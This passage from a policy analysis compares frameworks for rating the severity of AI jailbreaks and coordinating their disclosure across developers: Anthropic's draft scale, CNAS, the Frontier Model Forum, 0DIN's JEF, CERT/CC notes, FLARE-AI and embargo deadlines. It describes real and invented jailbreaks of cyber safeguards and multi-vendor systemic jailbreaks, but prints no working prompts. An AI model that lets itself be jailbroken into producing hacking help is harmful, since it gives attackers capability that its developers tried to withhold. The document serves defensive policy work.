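A grader rates a jailbreak by scoring it on four axes. The table combines the draft's criteria with the wording of the June proposal, which Resilient Cyber reproduces.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
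|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| **Breadth:** how many offensive tasks it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
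| **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort an attacker needs once they know the technique | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with a single prompt, or on the first or second try |
| **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public |

Capability gain is how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs to use the jailbreak. A jailbreak that took an AI specialist a week to reproduce might still yield exploits that experienced hackers could not write, so it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because if the model lists twenty supposed vulnerabilities and only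 two are real, the attacker needs expertise to pick them out.

The grader adds the four scores and converts the sum into a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the grader assigns CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known the jailbreak is.

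The level calculated from the sum is a floor. Graders may raise it if they think the calculation underestimates the real risk, but may not lower it. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it:

- The model has produced something severe in itself, such as a hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no way to fix the problem soon.
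- An attacker could combine the jailbreak with other unresolved findings to do much more harm.

Anthropic allows a narrow jailbreak to receive a high rating, so it accepts that narrowness alone does not determine how serious a jailbreak is. Its stronger defence of Fable 5 was the comparison with weaker models, and that comparison is decisive in the scale.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell. In two of its hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to find the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell then, so the jailbreak counts as severe. In another case, someone gets a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the rating falls to CJS-0. The CVSS base score for Log4Shell itself is still 10.0, because it does not depend on what other tools can do.

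By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would probably also rate CJS-0 or close to it. The rating would be higher if officials had evidence that the jailbreak let users do more than they could with weaker models. With the scale, both sides could have tested that specific question, but they would have had to examine the same evidence to agree on the answer.

### CNAS's axes

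A few days before Anthropic proposed its rating, CNAS proposed one for US officials to use. Its four axes are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality ranges from a single prompt to many prompts across several domains. Unlocks describes how dangerous the output is, from minor or already available capabilities to ones that could cause severe harm and would otherwise be out of reach.

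Diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The rating is lowest when only one sophisticated team can use it. It rises when moderately capable groups share methods, rises further when the technique is published, and is highest when there is a published prompt that anyone can paste. Anthropic uses two criteria for this, discoverability and ease of weaponization.

Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, for a longer conversation, or for a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Depth matters because a model that completes a long task can do much of the attack itself instead of only giving advice. Within days, the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 went from working for single exchanges to working for multi-step tasks with tools, which would have raised its depth rating sharply.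 A grader using Anthropic's scale could include depth under ease of weaponization, where scores rise as the model does more of the work, but might easily overlook it.

CNAS wants the government to match its response to the overall risk, from having the developer patch the jailbreak, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off public access. But it provides no numbers and no rule for combining the axes, so officials would have to judge for themselves how serious a jailbreak is when, for example, its output is very dangerous but only one team can reproduce the method.

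### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework applies to jailbreaks that bypass cybersecurity safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system. *Explained* (Kumari) reports that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026.

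The framework has two severity components and two likelihood components, each scored from 0 to 3. The severity components are capability gain, meaning what new or restricted capability the jailbreak unlocks, and capability scope, meaning how broad or powerful that capability is. The likelihood components are ease of deployment, meaning how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice, and ease of discovery, meaning how easily others can find and reproduce it.

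These components correspond closely to Anthropic's four axes, in the same order. The Forum probably built on Anthropic's draft, since Anthropic is a member and said in July that it wanted to turn the draft into an agreed standard. Microsoft and Google also took part in both efforts. But the two frameworks are not interchangeable, because the Forum's capability scope covers power as well as breadth, while Anthropic's breadth axis mainly counts targets, tasks and types of attack. A jailbreak that unlocks one extremely powerful capability might score higher on scope than on breadth.

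### One jailbreak on five scales

None of these frameworks has a component for the number of developers whose models are affected. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for generative AI, does count them. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* introduces its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) as a common way to compare jailbreak tactics, like CVSS for software flaws. The formula, as applied in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, is

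JEF score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.30*R* + 0.30*F*)

where *V* is the share of tested developers affected, *M* is the share of models affected, *R* is the share of subjects to which the jailbreak can be adapted, and *F* is the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 developers and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95.

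The invented jailbreak from the discussion of CVE records can test all five scales. It worked on models from Developers A, B and C in 7, 4 and 9 of 10 attempts, and never on Developer D's. For this example, it gets answers about many kinds of hacking but no other subject, and only in single exchanges. With its help, an experienced hacker can write working exploits days faster than with any other available tool. A specialist spent three months finding it and is keeping it confidential. The answers have 80% fidelity.

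On Anthropic's scale, capability gain and breadth would both be high, though experts might dispute whether saving days of work deserves the top score for capability gain. Discoverability would be 0. Ease of weaponization would depend on the model. If the observed success rates are accurate and attempts are independent, the chance of success within two tries is 91% on A (1 − 0.3²), 64% on B (1 − 0.6²) and 99% on C (1 − 0.1²). The same text could therefore get different levels on different models. A grader might also raise the level for C, an open-weight model, because Developer C cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

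On CNAS's axes, the jailbreak has moderate universality, the lowest depth, high unlocks and the lowest diffusion. Ratings on the Forum's components would probably be similar to Anthropic's. For the JEF score, *V* and *M* are both 0.75 if we count one model per developer. *R* is 0 because the jailbreak cannot be adapted to other subjects. The score is 10 × (0.1875 + 0.1125 + 0 + 0.24) = 5.4.

The scales differ more clearly when one fact about the jailbreak changes.

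| Case | CVSS 3.1 | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS | 0DIN's JEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original jailbreak** | 0.0 or 4.3 | High on three axes, 0 for discoverability | High on three components, low for discovery | High unlocks, lowest depth and diffusion | 5.4 |
| **Someone publishes the text** | No change | Discoverability rises to the maximum | Ease of discovery rises | Diffusion rises to the maximum | 5.4 |
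| **It works only on model A** | No change | No change for A | No change for A | No change | 3.4 |
| **Free tools catch up** | No change | Falls to CJS-0 | Capability gain falls | Unlocks falls to the minimum | 5.4 |

None of these changes affects a CVSS score. Only the number of models and developers affects a JEF score, so a jailbreak that gets a harmless recipe from every chatbot could score higher than one that gets a dangerous exploit from a single model. The other three scales account for how dangerous and how available the output is, but give the same rating whether one company or five have to act.

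### Developers as graders

0DIN has no model of its own to defend, but Anthropic and the other Forum members will mostly rate jailbreaks of their own products. Resilient Cyber warns that a framework owned by these companies will have the same credibility problem as a software supplier's own scoring system. By contrast, the NVD's score for Log4Shell came from analysts at NIST, which did not make Log4j.

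Anthropic's floor rule offers some protection, since a developer cannot calculate a high level and then lower it to avoid awkward publicity. But the developer sets the four scores that determine the floor. A capability gain of zero ends the rating immediately, so a company that wants a low result only has to justify that one score. The company may also hold the best evidence, such as how the model performs without its safeguards, which outsiders can't easily check.

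Resilient Cyber would prefer to give the work to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8, covers many AI weaknesses and focuses first on AI agents. The article's author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the US National Security Agency. Moving the framework there would give outsiders a say in the rules, though developers would still be involved. Someone would still have to apply the rules to each jailbreak, and an independent grader would need access to the model and the finder's evidence, as CAISI apparently had when it checked Anthropic's classifier.

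The discoverability score also creates an incentive for finders. A jailbreak scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but the same jailbreak gets the maximum score if someone posts it online. This makes sense for measuring present danger, because far more people can use a published jailbreak. But a developer that based its rewards on the CJS level would pay careful finders less for the same discovery. A bounty could avoid this by leaving out discoverability or by scoring the jailbreak as if it were public.

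### The moving baseline

The case for comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is strong because a developer might otherwise treat a model's explanation of a well-known flaw as an emergency and have less time for new dangers. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to Fable 5's normal use. It tries to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but sees a benefit in letting it find those that such models can find, so that defenders can fix them.

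A rating made this way goes out of date, however, so it should carry a date and name the tools the grader used for comparison. Otherwise, later readers will not know whether it still applies. The rating also depends on what other companies do. If one developer releases a powerful hacking model with weak safeguards, attackers gain less capability from jailbreaking other developers' models. New ratings for those jailbreaks would correctly be lower, even though the overall danger has grown.

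A more basic problem is that developers could use each other's models to dismiss a transferable jailbreak. Suppose the same jailbreak works on models from developers A, B and C, which are equally capable, and no other tool can match them. Developer A could argue that the jailbreak adds nothing because an attacker can get the same help from B's model, and B could say the same about C's. If all three argued this way, each would assign CJS-0 to a weakness that gives attackers a new ability. In Anthropic's draft, existing tools can include "comparable publicly deployed resources", but that phrase leaves unclear whether a model counts if it helps only after the same jailbreak. Graders could avoid the circular reasoning by comparing the jailbroken model's output with what other tools provide without the jailbreak. By that standard, all three developers would report a high capability gain.

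The same question affects Anthropic's comparison in the Fable 5 case. If Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the vulnerabilities in response to ordinary requests, the capability was already available. If the testers had to jailbreak those models too, the result could mean that several models shared a weakness. Resilient Cyber's summary does not specify which method Anthropic used.

### Biology and the setting of an attack

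The Anthropic and Forum scales cover only hacking. A jailbreak that gets a model to answer questions about both hacking and biological weapons could receive CJS-0 because the hacking advice is old, even if the biology advice is dangerous. CNAS's axes apply to any subject, and their highest universality rating is for jailbreaks that work across several domains.

The numerical scales would be difficult to extend to biology. A grader can run existing scanners on the same software as the jailbroken model and compare the results, but often cannot test a biological answer without dangerous laboratory work. Ratings of capability gain would depend more on expert opinion, and developers would have good reasons not to publish the details behind them. The biology bounties avoid part of the problem by using fixed questions to decide whether a jailbreak qualifies for payment, but this does not provide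 a public scale for comparing the severity of different jailbreaks.

How serious a jailbreak is also depends on the model's tools and permissions. Resilient Cyber argues that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is a very different risk from jailbreaking a model that can act on a company's live systems, even if the technique is identical. Kumari reports that Microsoft similarly recommends judging an incident by consequences such as unauthorised access, not by the technique alone. Tools and permissions matter most when an outsider manipulates a company's AI agent. A criminal who wants help writing malware can choose whichever vulnerable model is most useful, so the jailbreak's general rating matters more in that case than how any one company has set up its chatbot.

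### Whether the number of developers belongs in the score

One can reasonably argue that a severity rating should leave out the number of affected developers. An attacker needs only one model, and a jailbreak of the most capable model may be more dangerous than a jailbreak of ten weaker models. JEF gives up to 4 of its 10 points for the share of developers and models affected, so a jailbreak can score higher for working on models that add little danger. The score also depends on which models the testers include. If they add a fifth developer's model and it resists the invented jailbreak, the JEF score falls from 5.4 to 4.8, though nothing has changed for A, B or C.

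But the number of vulnerable models does affect how long the danger lasts. If only A's model is vulnerable, A can end most of the risk by blocking the jailbreak. If B's and C's models are vulnerable too, attackers can move to them, and A's rating would not show this. A separate list of tested models, with a rating for each, would show both the worst case and the work that remains. It would also prevent a low rating on a weak model from hiding a high one on a stronger model that is vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

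## Telling every affected developer

If a jailbreak works on models from five companies and the finder reports it to only one, the other four companies' models stay vulnerable. An attacker who gets a refusal from one model can take the same request to another, as FAR.AI warned in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A fix at one company may therefore protect that company's reputation but not the people an attacker wants to harm.

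The company that received the report could warn the others, but it has little commercial reason to. It would have to admit that its safeguards failed and spend its engineers' time explaining how, while a rival got the benefit. It might also have to jailbreak the rival's model to find out whether that model was vulnerable. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

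Whoever finds a weakness usually has to tell the affected developers themselves. A careful researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations, and filling in all their forms could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers tell only one developer, or nobody.

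Some professional testers have set their own disclosure rules. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the evaluator Transluce treats universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities and gives developers advance notice of them. Such a policy governs when the evaluator's staff contact a company, but it can't require the company to respond.

### How one software flaw reaches many suppliers

Since 1988, CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws that affect many suppliers. A finder sends it one report. CERT/CC notifies the suppliers whose products may be vulnerable, and they investigate and prepare fixes during an embargo. CERT/CC then publishes a vulnerability note that lists, for each supplier, when it was notified, the status of its products and any statement it has made. Barton-Cooper and Gleave stress that no single supplier owns the finding or can suppress it indefinitely.

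Suppliers rarely move at the same speed. One may have a fix ready before another has opened the report, and a leak from any of them endangers the others' customers. Longpre and colleagues point to Vultron, a protocol Allen Householder published in 2022. It describes a multi-party disclosure as a formal set of states, which helps suppliers and coordinators keep track of a case.

With a jailbreak, each developer also has to run the attack on its own model, and may deny that a successful attack is a vulnerability.

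### CERT/CC's notes on jailbreaks

CERT/CC has put at least two jailbreak cases through this process. In November 2024, David Kuszmar found a jailbreak for ChatGPT-4o. The case involved only one developer, but he still needed help to reach it. He tried and failed to contact OpenAI directly, then reported the jailbreak through CERT/CC's VINCE platform, according to SC Media, citing BleepingComputer. CERT/CC published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* on 30 January 2025.

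The second case involved most of the industry. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) appeared on 25 April under the number VU#667211. Kuszmar reported one of the jailbreaks and Jacob Liddle the other. Each used nearly identical wording to get past the safeguards of several companies' chatbots, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. CERT/CC considered both jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought their reach across so many services raised the risk.

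The text of the note lists eight services as vulnerable to the first jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. It lists all of these except Meta AI as vulnerable to the second. The note's vendor entries differ from these lists.

| Vendor | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Statement | Status, first jailbreak | Status, second jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
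| **DeepSeek** | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March | Not affected | Unknown |
| **Anthropic** | 6 March | 50 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Google** | 6 March | 50 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Mistral AI** | 6 March | 50 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| **OpenAI** | 6 March | 50 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Meta** | 18 March | 38 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| **X** (for Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
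| **Microsoft** (for Copilot) | No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry |

DeepSeek's status is "not affected", but it did not claim that its model had refused. The example in the report seemed to reveal the model's system prompt and internal parameters, and DeepSeek replied that the model had made them up. It called this a "traditional jailbreak attack", not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its protections. The status therefore reflects a disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability, which also keeps jailbreaks out of CVE.

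The other six vendors supplied no statement for publication. Yet CERT/CC writes in the note's "Solution" section that various affected vendors have provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. Some companies may have told CERT/CC about fixes privately, but readers can't tell which ones. The note also doesn't explain why X was notified a month after most of the others, or indicate whether anyone notified Microsoft.

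CERT/CC also publishes the note in a machine-readable format. It supports only the statuses "known affected" and "known not affected" in that version, so the six vendors with an unknown status are missing. DeepSeek appears as not affected by the first jailbreak, although the note's text lists it among the vulnerable services. No vendor appears under the second jailbreak. A company that relied on an automated scan would find no vulnerable products and one that appeared safe.

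CERT/CC still helped two finders reach seven companies in the United States, China and France. A single public number covered all seven, whereas under the CVE rules each would probably have needed a separate identifier. But CERT/CC had no power to make any of the companies reply or to check their fixes. Several developers have opened new reporting channels since then, so a similar note might get more replies today.

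### Settling disputes and building a centre

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee had already proposed a way to deal with disagreements like DeepSeek's. In their 2024 scheme, called coordinated flaw disclosure, a developer documents what its model is for and what it should not do. Someone who finds a flaw then submits statistical evidence that the model departs from that description. If the developer disputes the report, an independent panel rules on it.

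Hundreds of red-teamers tried a version of this at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received detailed documentation of the model's intent and scope, wrote reports on a dedicated platform and could take disputes to an independent panel. This was good evidence that people can run such a process for a few days with a willing developer, but weaker evidence that a company would accept a ruling against its main product.

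Adjudication also deals with one model at a time. If Developer A promises in its documentation that its model will refuse hacking requests and Developer B does not, a panel could uphold a report against A and reject the same report against B. The ruling would not ensure that a third developer heard about the jailbreak.

In March 2025, a paper by 34 authors proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center. Longpre and Appel, two of the authors, explain that it would receive flaw reports in a standard form and route them to everyone affected. The paper also includes a checklist for evaluators, template legal language that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research, and designs for flaw bounties. The legal protection matters for coordination because researchers who fear legal action may not report flaws, and the centre can only pass on reports it receives.

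The paper recommended that someone create the centre. Several of its authors went on to build the reporting tool instead.

### FLARE-AI, from form to routing

On 1 July 2026, Zhu and her co-authors released FLARE-AI, an open-source website that leads a reporter through eight steps. The invented jailbreak from earlier sections, which gets models A, B and C to answer questions about hacking, would go through them roughly as follows.

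1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact. Here the answers are no, yes and no, so the form would presumably treat the jailbreak as a vulnerability, not an incident.
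2. The finder selects the affected systems, A, B and C, and can add contact details.
3. In the middle steps, the finder describes the flaw, its likely effects, how to reproduce it and any plan to publish. The form shows the usage policies of the selected developers, so that the finder can identify which rule the model's answers break. Only six fields are compulsory, and a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30.
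4. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that both people and software can read. By default it keeps no copy on its servers.
5. The finder downloads the file and chooses who should get it. FLARE-AI preselects the developers of A, B and C, along with suitable coordinators and databases, and would send the report to them by email or through a direct connection to their systems.

The design would give developers the full technical details and incident databases only public information. Restricting the details matters more for a jailbreak than for most flaws, because anyone who receives the text can use it immediately.

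FLARE-AI saves the finder from writing the same report several times, but it doesn't do most of a coordinator's work. Nobody tests model D, and its developer hears nothing unless the finder thinks to add that model to the report. Nobody decides whether A's problem and B's are the same, or gets the three developers to agree on a publication date. In the consultations, academic researchers were unsure whether to select every affected model or just say that a flaw was widespread. Security researchers warned that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system.

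The tool may also conflict with Anthropic's disclosure terms. A single report about Claude and Gemini, sent to both developers, would disclose Claude's weakness to Google, which the terms forbid without Anthropic's written consent. The finder might have to split the report in two, which would defeat much of the tool's purpose.

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta advised on the design of FLARE-AI, and some of the organisations that helped to develop it have committed to connect their systems. But the July announcement describes the site as a demo that delivers reports to "a few organizations" that have agreed to receive them. For other organisations, the tool produces a list of recipients and a file, which the finder has to send. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the tool routes submissions directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, a stronger claim than Zhu and colleagues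 make. The team has tested prototypes with security researchers who re-reported flaws they had already found, but has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### A clearinghouse with four functions

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an organisation that would do the work FLARE-AI leaves out. It would have four functions:

- It would accept jailbreaks from users and outside researchers all year round, after checking who they are.
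- It would grade each one against a standard rubric written with input from all the leading developers, and would ask outside specialists to check whether the model's answers were really dangerous.
- It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would also help developers share remedies, for example by hosting data for training classifiers.
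- After the embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that the developers provide, and release statistics on how often each model is jailbroken, how severely, and how long fixes take.

Notifying every affected developer at the same time would prevent the problem of one developer keeping a report to itself. It would also avoid staggered dates like those in VU#667211. The shared training data could matter even more, because a developer that receives only a warning has to find its own fix, and a small developer might not have the staff to do that quickly.

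The plan carries a serious security risk because the clearinghouse would have to hold working attacks on many companies' models, including some not yet fixed, to grade jailbreaks. That collection would be an obvious target for criminals and foreign intelligence services. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that any central store of flaws carries this risk, and FLARE-AI reduces it by keeping no reports. Identity checks would make it harder for a criminal to pose as a researcher, but would also deter finders who want to stay anonymous. CERT/CC, by contrast, lets people reporting vulnerabilities withhold their names.

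Barton-Cooper and Gleave present the clearinghouse as a medium-term goal and name no organisation that has agreed to run it. Mozilla's 0DIN resembles a clearinghouse in some respects, because it buys and scores jailbreaks for any developer's model, but it also sells early access to those jailbreaks.

### The government process that CNAS proposes

CNAS would give much of this work to two US agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would hold monthly meetings with developers to compare the state of attacks and defences. They would also run a standing process to receive new jailbreaks, reproduce each one and its variants, test it on models across the industry, rate the risk, share information within the government and authorise public disclosure.

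The cross-model testing is the most useful addition. In the invented case, CAISI could try the jailbreak on model D, so the finder would not have to guess whether its developer needed a warning. The government is also the only proposed coordinator that can respond when a developer does nothing.

However, CNAS designed the process to help officials decide how to respond to a jailbreak, and its list of tasks does not explicitly include notifying every affected developer. Officials could do so at the monthly meetings, but a month is a long time to wait for news of an unpatched jailbreak. Officials could also refuse to authorise disclosure, and CNAS sets no deadline after which the finder may publish anyway.

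The US government already has a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, that collects reports of software flaws that AI models discover, removes duplicates and passes them to suppliers through CERT/CC's VINCE platform (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises for the programme overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle's stated purpose covers only flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. Its managers would have to expand that purpose before it could handle jailbreaks, but they already have a link to VINCE.

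### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The largest US developers already have their own private channel. In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from advanced AI. As of May 2026, the members were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The agreement covers threats to the models, capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and vulnerabilities, which the Forum says include jailbreaks.

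A company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. Google could use an OpenAI jailbreak to improve its classifiers or test its next model, but not to win customers from OpenAI. The list doesn't include passing information to governments, and the Forum says it is still exploring how to share with them.

Little is publicly known about how much the members use the channel. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from about a year after the signing, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories" and that this has helped them make their models safer. It does not give the number of jailbreaks shared, response times, or any example of a fix that began with a competitor's warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum's members to publish such information.

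The clearest outside confirmation of the channel concerns adversarial distillation, a commercial threat in which a company trains its model on a rival's outputs without permission. OpenAI told reporters that it shares information about this through the Forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The members all want to stop outsiders from copying their models. They have less reason to tell each other about jailbreaks, because a warning may help a direct competitor more than the company that gives it.

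The jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was a natural test of the agreement, because Anthropic and Amazon, whose researchers helped to jailbreak the model, are both members of the Forum. Anthropic complained that it had received only "verbal evidence", which suggests that the Forum's channel did not deliver a written report with the prompts and outputs. However, CNAS's account does not mention the Forum, and Amazon may have contacted Anthropic in some other way.

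An independent finder can't use the channel directly, because so far only members take part. A finder could tell one member and hope that it informs the rest. Anthropic's bounty terms let it share what participants submit, so it could pass their jailbreaks on, but the finder couldn't check whether it had. As of May 2026, the Forum was still planning a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models.

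### Choosing a coordinator

The three kinds of coordinator have different strengths.

| | Industry body | Government office | Independent centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS's process at CAISI and the NSA | CERT/CC, or the proposed clearinghouse |
| **Trust** | Members share secrets with it, but outsiders cannot check its work | It can protect secrets, but developers may fear penalties | It has no model to defend, but would have to prove that it can guard dangerous material |
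| **Reach** | Six companies | Strongest over companies under US law | Any developer it can contact, though replies are voluntary |
| **Funding** | Member companies | Public money | CISA sponsors CERT/CC; developers would pay the clearinghouse's bounties |
| **Antitrust limits** | Strict, because competitors exchange information directly | Fewer for reports to officials, depending on the law | Fewer if the centre relays reports, more if it brokers joint fixes |
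| **Open-weight and foreign developers** | No member from outside the US giants | Foreign developers may refuse to take part | CERT/CC has notified DeepSeek and Mistral AI, and can publish warnings for anyone running a copy |

Developers have practical reasons to be wary of sharing weaknesses with the government. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting obligations. In the Fable 5 case, the Commerce Department responded to a disputed jailbreak with export controls. CAISI is part of that department, so a developer might hesitate to tell CAISI about a jailbreak of its own model. But CAISI checked Anthropic's new classifier before the government lifted the controls, so a developer may also need an official tester to confirm a fix.

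Foreign developers have even less reason to trust the process CNAS describes. The NSA collects foreign intelligence, and a company such as DeepSeek could reasonably suspect the agency of keeping a useful jailbreak for itself. The Forum is not neutral either, because its members use it to coordinate against unauthorised copying by Chinese companies, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of such copying. DeepSeek did respond to CERT/CC, and was the only vendor in VU#667211 to provide a statement.

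CERT/CC's independence is limited, however, because CISA sponsors its vulnerability notes. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* reports that CISA has lost staff and lacks a confirmed director. If CERT/CC's budget shrank, it might have to choose between handling jailbreaks and handling the growing number of software flaws that Gold Eagle sends through VINCE. Money from developers would reduce that risk but would give them influence over the body that publishes their failures. Charging every participating developer a fixed fee in advance would be safer than relying on voluntary contributions, which a company could withdraw after a bad report.

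Antitrust law limits how closely competitors can work together. Two developers may serve the public by comparing notes on a jailbreak, but if they go on to discuss release dates or spending on safeguards, it can look like collusion. The Forum designed its legal arrangements around this problem. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also gave US companies some protection when they shared threat indicators with the government and each other. According to the Atlantic Council, the law lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress extended it only until September 2026. Even when the law is in force, companies cannot be certain that it covers jailbreaks, because a prompt that makes a model misbehave is an unusual kind of threat indicator. A centre that passes reports to each developer separately avoids some of the antitrust risk, because the competitors don't need to talk to each other.

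Open-weight models are difficult for every coordinator. Companies that run copies of model C need a warning, but nobody has a full list of them, and the Forum's confidential channel cannot reach them. Hugging Face, one of FLARE-AI's partners, hosts many downloadable models and could at least attach a notice to the original. Beyond that, the coordinator has to issue a public warning, which attackers will also read.

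## How fast to disclose, and how much to publish

A coordinator that warns several developers about a jailbreak also has to decide when to tell the public and how much detail to give. Software security has standard disclosure deadlines, but they are based on assumptions about how fixes reach users and how much work an attacker still has to do. Several of those assumptions fail for jailbreaks.

### The 45-day and 90-day deadlines

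Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC makes a flaw public 45 days after the first report, whether or not the suppliers have fixed it. It considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter limit would help. It won't wait indefinitely, because finders who see no responsible disclosure often publish on their own to force suppliers to act. CERT/CC may publish sooner if a threat is especially serious or attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a standard or the core of an operating system. In its guidance for suppliers, CERT/CC counts from its first attempt to contact them, so a supplier can't delay publication by ignoring the message.

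Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, gives suppliers 90 days to fix a flaw. If a supplier releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it, then publishes the details. A supplier that is almost ready can get a 14-day grace period. The deadline is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. The team's researchers had previously spent over a decade letting suppliers choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, suppliers fixed 1,867 of 1,927 flaws (96.9%) within the 90 days or the grace period.

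Google has extended its disclosure deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest wait, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, weaknesses in processors from several makers. Like a jailbreak that works on many models, they came from a shared approach to design rather than shared code.

### What changes for jailbreaks

When the developer of a hosted model changes a classifier, every user gets the change at once, if the change also covers partners' products. Users don't need the extra 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing patches, which is a reason for shorter disclosure deadlines.

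The second difference is a reason to publish less. Project Zero argues that publishing the few flaws that suppliers don't fix by its deadline does little harm. Its reports usually cover only one of several flaws that an attack needs, and an attacker skilled enough to build the rest could usually have found another way in. A jailbreak prompt can be the whole attack, and using it takes little skill, so Project Zero's good experience with publishing unfixed flaws doesn't carry over to prompts.

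An embargo also protects people only while nobody else finds the same weakness. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on the release of powerful models, argues that AI agents are weakening this protection for software flaws, because many people can now use them to find the same flaw cheaply. Open-source maintainers debated the problem in April 2026 on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026). One contributor was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered with a language model, which would make an embargo pointless. Elsewhere in the archive, a coordinator whose projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days complained of so many reports that accidents were breaking embargoes before fixes were ready.

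If the chance that someone else finds a jailbreak in any given week is a constant *q*, the chance that someone does so within *t* days is 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*t*/7). This table uses two invented weekly rates to show how much the rate of rediscovery matters.

| Chance of rediscovery per week | Within 7 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 5% | 28% | 48% |
| **20%** | 20% | 76% | 94% |

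At the higher rate, a jailbreak would almost certainly stop being secret before a 90-day embargo ended. The rate for jailbreaks is unknown and probably varies a lot between models. For example, FAR.AI's random search cheaply found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but found none for Claude Fable 5.

### Proposals for faster disclosure

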